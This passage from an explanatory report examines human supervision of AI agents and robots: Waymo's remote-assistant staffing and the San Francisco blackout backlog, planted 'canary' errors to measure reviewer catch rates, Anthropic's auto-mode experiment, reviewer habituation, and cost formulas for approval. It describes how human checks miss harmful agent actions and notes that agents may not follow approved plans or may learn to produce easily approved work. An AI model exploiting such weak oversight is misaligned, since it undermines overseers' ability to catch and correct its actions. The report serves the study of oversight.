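The first part takes longer when there are more robots to check, and the second takes longer when their situations differ more. If the two parts together add 30 seconds to each one-minute interaction in the example, the fan-out falls from ten to seven.

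Neglect time can also be shorter in practice than in a test. Olsen and Wood first measured it by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress alone. Those times were consistently too long. People often stepped in early because they could see a dead end ahead, or gave the robot only short tasks because they didn't trust it with longer ones. The researchers got better predictions by measuring how long robots stayed active between commands from real users.

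Simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seem to contradict the idea that fan-out is an upper limit. The largest team one person could manage was always at least as large as the formula predicted, probably because robots surveying an area can wait for help. In the random example, an eleventh robot would use some of the operator's idle time, increasing the total work done, although each robot would wait longer. Fan-out is a sensible upper limit for systems that need prompt help, such as a car stopped in traffic.

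Researchers are still refining the estimate. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that its new model is more accurate than the common ones based on neglect time. An owner planning staffing should therefore measure real operators at work and treat the simple formula as a first estimate.

### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo's driverless taxis are a large example of supervision on request. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant.

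The 3,000 cars include parked and charging ones, so the ratio overstates the number of moving cars per assistant. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week. If they average 25 miles an hour, about 950 are moving at a typical moment, or 14 per assistant. Some of the 70 assistants belong to a team that handles more complex tasks, such as the aftermath of collisions. To keep 70 people on duty around the clock, a company needs nearly 400 employees if each works 30 productive hours a week.

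That month, US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote assistants. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries. He writes that if no assistant answers a request, the lorry should stay safe by itself, for instance by pulling off the motorway.

Waymo replied that its assistants don't watch the cars continuously. They respond when a car requests information, and their tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car continues to drive itself and can reject the advice. Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said it had never used it outside training. Tesla's staff have more direct control. According to the company's reply, they can, as a last resort,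 drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

Waymo puts the median one-way connection delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compares the companies' average delays, which range from 100 to 300 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no average. May Mobility reported the worst delay of any company, 500 milliseconds.

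Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice. Waymo says that a car receives advice, on average, within seconds of a request, and most of that time is probably spent finding an assistant and letting her study the scene. A faster connection hardly shortens the wait when no assistant is free.

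All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help. Without that number, the ratio of 43 cars per assistant reveals little about how busy the assistants are. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without a pause could answer every car in the fleet once every 21 minutes. The cars might request help that often, or only once a day, which would leave most of the assistants idle.

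Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not material to how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an assistant answers. That is reasonable, but the number may still matter for staffing, because a request can occupy an assistant even if the car later resolves it. Waymo also says that requests per mile have fallen substantially, so requests grow more slowly than mileage. A growing fleet needs that trend, but outsiders can't check Waymo's claim.

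Markey's office also questions the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It cites a federal investigation that found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey has asked the US road safety regulator to investigate the industry's practices and is preparing legislation.

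### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars had few problems at first. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that more cars met dark signals and requested confirmation as the power cut continued into the evening. A backlog formed, and some cars stood in traffic while they waited. Waymo then paused its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over, before returning them to their depots in waves.

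The delays also affected the people trying to deal with the stopped cars. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and emergency workers at least once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told California's regulator that stopped cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company did not say how many cars had stopped.

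Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account broadly supports him. The company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they worked during smaller power cuts. Each request could be sensible, but together there were more than the assistants could answer.

Axios reports in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections. But a single event can both increase the need for help and make it harder to provide.

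### How a backlog forms

Waymo hasn't published the number of requests, so the following example uses invented figures for everything except the 70 assistants and 3,000 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds, one assistant answers two a minute and 70 assistants answer 140. Suppose that dark signals cause 200 requests a minute for ten minutes. This requires each car to ask only once every 15 minutes. The number waiting at the end is

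$$(200 - 140) \times 10 = 600$$

The next car to send a request has to wait $600/140 \approx 4.3$ minutes while the assistants clear those 600 requests. That is about 500 times as long as the half-second a message takes to travel to the Philippines and back.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests then drop to 50 a minute, the assistants can clear 90 more than arrive each minute, and the queue disappears in just under seven minutes. If requests drop only to 130 a minute, clearing the queue takes an hour.

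Stopped cars can make the surge worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the cars in San Francisco were blocking others. He also suspects that companies sort and assign requests badly when there are too many, which could cause much longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Suppose that one request in five leads to another because a second car gets stuck behind the first, that one in five of those new requests leads to another, and so on. The 200 requests a minute become 250. After ten minutes, 1,100 requests are waiting, and the delay is nearly eight minutes.

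### Which growth people can keep up with

The same invented fleet shows what happens as a company expands. On an ordinary day, let each of the 3,000 cars ask for help once an hour, independently of the others. That makes 50 requests a minute on average, and chance typically moves the number by about $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$. To cover nearly all busy minutes, the company could plan for three times that variation above the average, or about 71 requests a minute. It would need 36 assistants on duty. Here are the figures for a fleet ten times as large:

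| Requests | Assistants for 3,000 cars | Assistants for 30,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, one per car per hour | 36 | 284 |
| Independent, but cars in the larger fleet ask a tenth as often | 36 | 36 |
| With a common cause, one per car every 15 minutes | 100 | 1,000 |

If cars request help independently, the larger fleet needs only about eight times the staff, because the share of cars needing help at once varies less in a large fleet. If engineers also make requests rarer as the fleet grows, the number of assistants can stay the same. Human supervision can keep up with this kind of growth, and Waymo might manage it this way, since it claims that its requests per mile are falling.

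A common cause removes the balancing effect because all the cars need help at once. The staffing figure in the last row of the table covers the average rate of requests during the surge, with no margin for random variation. Improving the cars' ordinary driving wouldn't necessarily reduce these numbers, since a car that normally needs help once a month could still need it at every traffic signal that has lost power. The company could keep 1,000 assistants on duty for the rare day when it needs them, but most would have almost nothing to do the rest of the time.

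A company can also limit the number of vehicles in service. In its reply to Markey, Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. This works best when demand for help builds gradually. In a power outage, the cars already on the road may all need help at once.

Waymo can now answer the common question once by telling the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as Jain explained to ABC7 News in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One human decision replaces thousands of confirmations, however large the fleet is. But someone first has to recognise that the requests share a cause and find an answer that is safe for every car, and a mistake in that answer could affect the entire fleet.

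The server agent's owner faces the same problem when a data centre fails. In the earlier example of a major outage, the detector raised 2,800 alarms in a day, which would take 70 hours to check. That is a day's work for 12 engineers, when the company most needs them to repair the data centre.

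## Measuring how many errors human reviewers catch

Checking every action prevents harm only if reviewers notice the harmful ones. The server agent's staffing figures are based on the assumption that a reviewer who spends 90 seconds on an action judges it correctly. A validator can test that assumption as she would test any other part of the system.

### Catch rates and false alarms

To judge a reviewer, a validator needs both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks.

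*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate of human reviewers. In one part of the experiment, 34 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping, and approved or denied each of its 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants caught 59.6% of the unrequested actions and wrongly denied 5.9% of the required ones.

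Going beyond a request isn't always harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved, perhaps because they were glad of it. Excluding that call raises the catch rate to 68%. More than one in three actions in the simulation were also unwanted, whereas only one in 1,000 of the server agent's actions is harmful. People may look less carefully when they rarely find anything.

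### Planting known errors

A validator who only watches reviewers will wait a long time for each harmful action and may never hear about the ones that everybody missed. She can avoid both problems by planting errors, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call "canaries" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

For the server agent, engineers could write harmful actions that resemble the agent's real mistakes and insert them into the reviewers' queue, with a safeguard so that approving one does nothing. Under the zero-failure rule, reviewers have to stop about 300 planted actions without missing any to support a catch rate of 99% with 95% confidence. If the validator allows one miss, the test needs about 474 planted actions.

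She also has to plant the harmful actions slowly, because reviewers who keep finding errors will probably look harder. With 84 reviewers on duty and 20 real harmful actions a day, each reviewer encounters one about every four working days. Planting all 300 in a single day would make harmful actions 16 times as common as usual. Planting 20 a day would still double the usual number, but that is closer to normal work and takes 15 days.

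To measure false alarms, the validator can mix in actions that several experts have agreed are harmless and count how many the reviewers block. Neither count is much use for judging individual reviewers. Each of the 84 would see fewer than four planted errors, too few to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The AI company Anthropic has run a large test of this kind on its programming agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, users approve or deny commands before they run. In "auto mode", a classifier (a separate AI model) makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two modes.

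Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no dangerous effect. The classifier judged the same commands, with these results:

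| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Because there were so many testers, chance could move the testers' figure by only about two percentage points either way.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people rather than tracking how each person's attention changed. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been approving them quickly from the start.

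The 13.6% figure may not apply to other reviewers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and developers might take more care on a real project. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones should be harder to catch. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and used the results to justify making auto mode the default for most subscribers. Anthropic did not report a false-alarm rate for the testers.

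Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures only weakly support the experiment's findings. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

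An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious about the classifier. The classifier missed 17% of 52 risky actions that the agent had really attempted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The post describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The later experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how often the testers caught a dangerous command, not how often a careful reviewer would.

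### What these rates would mean for the server agent

The server agent attempts 20 harmful actions a day, and its owner tolerates 0.2. Here is how many would get through if its reviewers performed like the people and the classifier in these experiments:

| Catch rate | Measured for | Harmful actions that get through each day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 19 |
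| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | 17.3 |
| 59.6% | Yan's participants | 8.1 |
| 89% | Anthropic's classifier | 2.2 |
| 99% | The rate the owner needs | 0.2 |

Nobody has tested reviewers on this agent, so the catch rate of 13.6% is only an illustration. At that rate, human approval would be almost worthless to the owner. To meet the limit of one harmful action in 100,000, the agent by itself could attempt no more than one in about 86,400, so it would have to be nearly safe enough to run without reviewers.

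False alarms would also stop almost 1,200 useful actions a day if reviewers blocked 5.9% of harmless actions, as Yan's participants did.

### Why people miss errors

Part of the problem is vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how a radiologist in a breast-screening programme may read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. After a long run of normal cases, people tend to expect another.

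Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this effect in software. They studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months of 2025. With the reviews ordered by each reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. A comparison of each reviewer's earlier and later reviews shows a smaller rise in the approval rate, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

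The agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They found that the requests hadn't become smaller, and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The reviewers who became much more approving also wrote fewer comments, while those whose approval rate stayed steady commented about as much as before. Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust. But approval rates don't measure how many errors reviewers catch, and nobody planted any errors, so the data can't show whether reviewers missed more of them.

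Even an alert reviewer can show automation bias, which means accepting a system's suggestion when it is wrong. If the server agent writes "deleting unused backup" beside a command, the reviewer may start from that description and look for reasons to agree. She might have noticed that the backup was in use if she had seen the command alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes reading experiments in which clinicians' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made an incorrect suggestion or missed a cancer.

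A reviewer also needs situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is going on. An engineer who only approves the agent's commands may not know that a colleague moved a database this morning, which she would know if she ran the servers herself. A command that would destroy the database could then look routine to her.

People lose skills that they stop using. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators get less practice and know less about the current state of the system as automation takes over more of the work, yet still have to take over when it fails, which is when the job is hardest. Sánchez reports one possible example from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. After doctors began using AI routinely, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma during colonoscopies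 done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the workload could also explain the drop.

### Approving commands and approving plans

Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work.

The 97% figure is not by itself evidence of carelessness, because 99.9% of the server agent's actions are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve all of those. Nor is the 39% figure evidence that people catch more danger in plans, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or because the agent misunderstood the request. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with some decisions than others. A plan sets out what the agent is trying to do, which the user knows something about, while a single command may make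 sense only to someone who has followed the previous twenty.

Reviewers can also miss errors when they check plans, because the agent may not follow them. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. If the server agent's plan reads "free up space on disk 4", a reviewer could reasonably approve it without learning which files the agent will delete.

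By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks off. These users may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) finds that software practitioners vary their oversight with the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they have. It warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since users may approve out of fatigue.

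### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two on the same task. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for sample size. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

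On average, the combinations did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$). The averages conceal a large difference between cases:

| Comparison with the better of the two | $g$ |
|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | 0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Tasks of creating content | 0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

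In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That person improves on the AI only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same experiment. When detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. People with advice therefore introduced four more errors than they corrected for every 100 reviews. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

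If that is right, human approval is most useful where people are better than the agent, and it may stop being useful as agents improve. However, the pooled experiments mostly concern advice on a single question. A person who approves an agent's actions can also prevent an irreversible one, and an average score may give that no extra weight.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. They found that only ten of the 74 papers behind the analysis told participants the correct answer after each case. With this feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone ($g = 0.12$), and without it they did slightly worse ($g = -0.17$), although neither estimate clearly differs from zero. The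 contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with $g = 0.30$ with feedback and $g = -0.31$ without it.

No experiment in the set varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The objection is still relevant to the server agent's reviewers, who learn of a missed error only if it causes visible trouble, perhaps weeks later, and someone traces it back to them. Planted errors could help, because the software can tell a reviewer as soon as she approves one.

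### Medical image reading

Breast screening offers the strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together on rare problems. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other, the AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, as Lund University explains. Sánchez reports the results:

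| | Standard reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Catch rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The researchers measured the catch rates without planting test cases, by waiting to see which women developed cancer before their next screening and counting those cancers as missed. With AI, the catch rate was about $6.4/(6.4+1.55) = 80.5\%$. The server agent's owner could do something similar by tracing each outage back to the action that caused it, though this works only for harm that is eventually discovered.

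These readers caught far more than Anthropic's testers, although fewer than one woman in 100 had cancer. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Radiologists have trained for years to find one kind of problem, and finding it is the purpose of their work, whereas the permission requests interrupted testers who were trying to finish a programming task. Even at a catch rate of 80.5%, reviewers would miss about four of the server agent's 20 daily harmful actions.

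MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by radiologists without AI. It shows that adding AI improved on the usual procedure, but it had no group in which the AI read alone, so it does not show whether radiologists using AI did better than the AI would have alone. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites non-randomised studies in which AI-supported reading also found 17% and 18% more cancers.

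The arrangement can also protect radiologists from automation bias. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as an independent third reader, and the two radiologists didn't see its result. Any examination it scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional reading.

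Software has helped doctors in colonoscopy, as it has in screening. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted them in real time, and in 40.4% without it. AI assistance has been less successful in open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Access to a more accurate model barely improved the doctors' scores, much as Vaccaro and colleagues' results would lead us to expect.

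In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a more recent study, doctors with AI did about as well as the AI alone, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large advantage for either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies, most of which report benefits, usually on short-term measures of a single task rather than on patient outcomes.

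### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to make the agent's work easier to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that searches the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The researchers began with the existing display, a long record of steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the children's price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed.

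The researchers then tried several ways of summarising the record. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so easier questions may explain part of the gap. But participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process.

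The last study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions, each linked to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of each set were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from two to none.

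With the new display, participants took about 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer, down from 271. But they were also more confident when they missed an error, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 under the old display. All these figures are rough because there were so few participants, but they still give validators a reason to measure the catch rate directly, since faster and more confident reviewers don't necessarily catch more errors.

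Another remedy is to ask people fewer questions. Yan had a second group of participants write rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but participants blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. A third group saw only the actions that an AI model selected. The model selected all seven unwanted actions, but participants approved 46% of them.

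Yan's participants spent about two minutes on 18 actions, so the experiment couldn't show whether fewer requests would help after hours of work, when fatigue matters more. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. All three groups felt similarly in control, which is another reason not to use reviewers' impressions as a measure of safety.

Explanations and training have also helped less than hoped. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference on average. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI.

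### Remedies that remain proposals

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent erodes the skills needed to supervise it. They add that training could make this worse. If a developer trains the agent on reviewers' approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, the agent will learn to produce more work like that. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was trained partly on users' ratings, which shows that this kind of feedback can go wrong, though those users were rating a chatbot's replies rather than its actions.

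There is still little evidence that reviewers' abilities suffer lasting damage. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts and on early research into people who write essays with AI. Sánchez considers the medical evidence too limited to show how large or lasting the loss of skill is. The evidence for short-term inattention is stronger, and it is enough to justify testing remedies.

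Mitchell and colleagues compile a long list of them from research on automation, and add a few of their own. For the server agent, the main ones could work like this:

- The reviewer records what she would do about an alert before she sees the agent's proposal, so that the proposal can't anchor her judgement.
- She approves a complete piece of work, such as everything the agent wants to do about one full disk, instead of 50 separate commands.
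- Before an irreversible action, the software asks her what assumption her approval depends on.
- She takes regular breaks, rotates between reviewing and other work, and sometimes runs the servers without the agent to keep up her skills.
- If she misses several planted errors, she stops reviewing for the day or receives more training.
- The company doesn't reward her for how much of the agent's work she approves.

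Yu and colleagues suggest similar measures for code review, including a second check whenever one person has approved a long run of requests. Some of these ideas have support from other settings, but neither paper tests whether they help people who supervise AI agents catch more errors. A company could test one by introducing it for half its reviewers and planting the same errors for everyone to find.

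Reviewers may resist being measured. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI, and acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Monitoring can also distort reviewers' work. If a company judged them by how often they rejected actions, they could improve their scores by blocking harmless ones.

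## Weighing the cost of waiting for a human

Even reviewers who caught every harmful action would slow the server agent down, because all 20,000 of its daily actions would have to wait for approval, although only 20 are harmful. Requiring approval is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the delay and the reviewers' time.

### What waiting costs

Some actions are useless if they come late. If a disk will fill in five minutes and the agent needs approval to add storage, an approval that takes ten minutes won't prevent the outage.

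Waiting also lowers output when nothing is urgent. Suppose an incident takes 50 actions, and the agent chooses each one after seeing the result of the last. Even if a reviewer is always free, a 90-second review of each action adds 75 minutes to the incident. Hiring more reviewers doesn't shorten this delay, because the agent can't choose its next action until it has carried out the current one. A reviewer could instead spend five minutes reviewing a plan for the whole incident, but the agent might not follow it.

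A system that needs approval also can't work where it has no link to a person. A drone deep in a mine may have no radio signal. The server agent could lose contact with its reviewers when the network fails, and that failure might be the fault it needs to repair.

### Approval, veto and later review

A person can judge an action before it happens, while it is happening or afterwards:

| | Delay added to each action | Harm it can prevent |
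|---|---|---|
| Approval before | Time in the queue, plus 90 seconds of judging | Any harm the reviewer recognises |
| Veto during | None, or a fixed pause | Harm that develops more slowly than the person reacts |
| Review afterwards | None | Lasting effects, if someone can still reverse the action |

While an engineer spends 90 seconds judging one action, the server agent starts about 20 more. She could stop a data transfer that takes an hour, but not a deletion that takes a second.

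The owner could give the engineer more time by having the agent announce each deletion and wait two minutes. The deletion then goes ahead unless someone objects, which limits the delay. But if the engineer is too busy to look, harmful deletions also go ahead. When a system must wait for approval, overloaded reviewers hold up useful work, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut.

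*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight by timing, though laws often treat them as the same thing. Control operates before or during an action and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage and encourage people to avoid new ones. For example, a bank that reverses a fraudulent payment the next day is exercising oversight.

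A person who watches a system live falls between the two categories. Manheim and Homewood call this active oversight, and point out that it prevents harm only when the person also has some means of control. An engineer who could see the server agent deleting files in real time, but had no way to halt it, would be unable to prevent the loss.

Live supervision is sometimes impossible. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which works too fast for a person to intervene, so engineers set its limits in advance. Supervising a language model as it changes the code of a complex program is hard mainly because even the program's developers often can't foresee what a change will do. Automated tests or formal proofs may therefore reveal more than a person watching the edits.

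### A break-even rule

The owner can compare the costs and benefits of approval with a simple formula. As before, let $p$ be the chance that an action is harmful and $c$ the catch rate. Let $L$ be the average loss from a harmful action, $R$ the cost of reviewing one action and $D$ the cost of delaying it. Approval pays if

$$p \times c \times L > R + D$$

Suppose that reviewers cost $60 an hour, so 90 seconds of their time costs $1.50, and that each delay costs the owner $0.50. Approving everything then costs $40,000 a day. The loss from a harmful action must exceed the following amounts for approval to pay:

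| Catch rate | All actions (1 in 1,000 harmful) | Deletions only (1 in 20 harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | $14,700 | $294 |
| 89% | $2,250 | $45 |

The catch rates are those of Anthropic's testers and its classifier, and the last column again assumes that deletions cause all the harm. Limiting approval to deletions lowers the break-even loss by a factor of 50, far more than replacing poor reviewers with good ones would.

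The formula leaves out false alarms. If reviewers wrongly blocked 5.9% of useful actions, as Yan's participants did, and each one cost the owner $10, false alarms would add about $0.59 to the cost of reviewing an action. At those participants' catch rate of 59.6%, the break-even loss for all actions would rise from about $3,360 to $4,340. The owner might also underestimate $L$ by counting the company's losses but not its customers'.

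American courts use a similar comparison, the Learned Hand formula, which finds a party negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or $B < P \times L$. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin applies the formula to human supervision of AI in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, using the example of a program that detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see. The burden of verifying its results "effectively approaches infinity" because the doctor has no way to do it. In the break-even formula, the doctor's catch rate would be close to zero, so requiring approval wouldn't be worthwhile however large the loss.

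### When a late answer is worthless

A fixed cost of $0.50 is a reasonable estimate if delay only makes work slower. With a deadline, the cost depends on the chance of missing it. If an action is worth $V$ before the deadline and nothing afterwards, the expected cost of delay is

$$D = V \times P(\text{the answer comes after the deadline})$$

Suppose a disk will fill in 15 minutes, and preventing the outage is worth $5,000. Engineers take ten minutes on average to answer an approval request. If their response times follow an exponential distribution, as waiting times often do, 22% of answers will come too late, and the expected cost of delay is about $1,100. If the action has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing harm and engineers catch 89% of harmful actions, requiring approval is worthwhile only if a harmful action would cost well over $1 million.

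The owner therefore needs to know how often answers miss the deadline, which she can't tell from the average response time. She could measure it by sending harmless test requests at random times, including at night. If nobody answers a real request in time, the agent could add reserve storage, which an engineer can remove later. But if the only option is to delete data permanently, the owner may prefer to let the disk fill.

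### Driving on Mars

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to get there. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that during two rover drives in December 2025, the distance was 362 million kilometres and the signal took about 20 minutes. An operator who saw a rock in the rover's path would be seeing it about 20 minutes late, and a command to stop would take another 20 minutes to arrive.

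The usual solution is for engineers on Earth to study the images, choose a series of waypoints and send the rover the whole route. For the drives on 8 and 10 December, NASA had Anthropic's model Claude choose the waypoints from orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the Perseverance rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

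Anthropic reports that the engineers made only minor changes to the routes. In one place, ground-level pictures that Claude had not received showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the engineers divided the route there more finely. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve their planning time. Two successful drives are little evidence of reliability, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Still, the drives show that people can check an AI's work without adding much delay when the machine has to wait anyway, as the rover did for its plan from Earth.

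Approving each short movement would be much slower. In its standard self-driving mode, Perseverance averages about 93 metres an hour. If it had to stop every ten metres and wait 40 minutes for permission, the 246-metre drive would take about 19 hours instead of less than three. It would take even longer if the link to Earth were interrupted.

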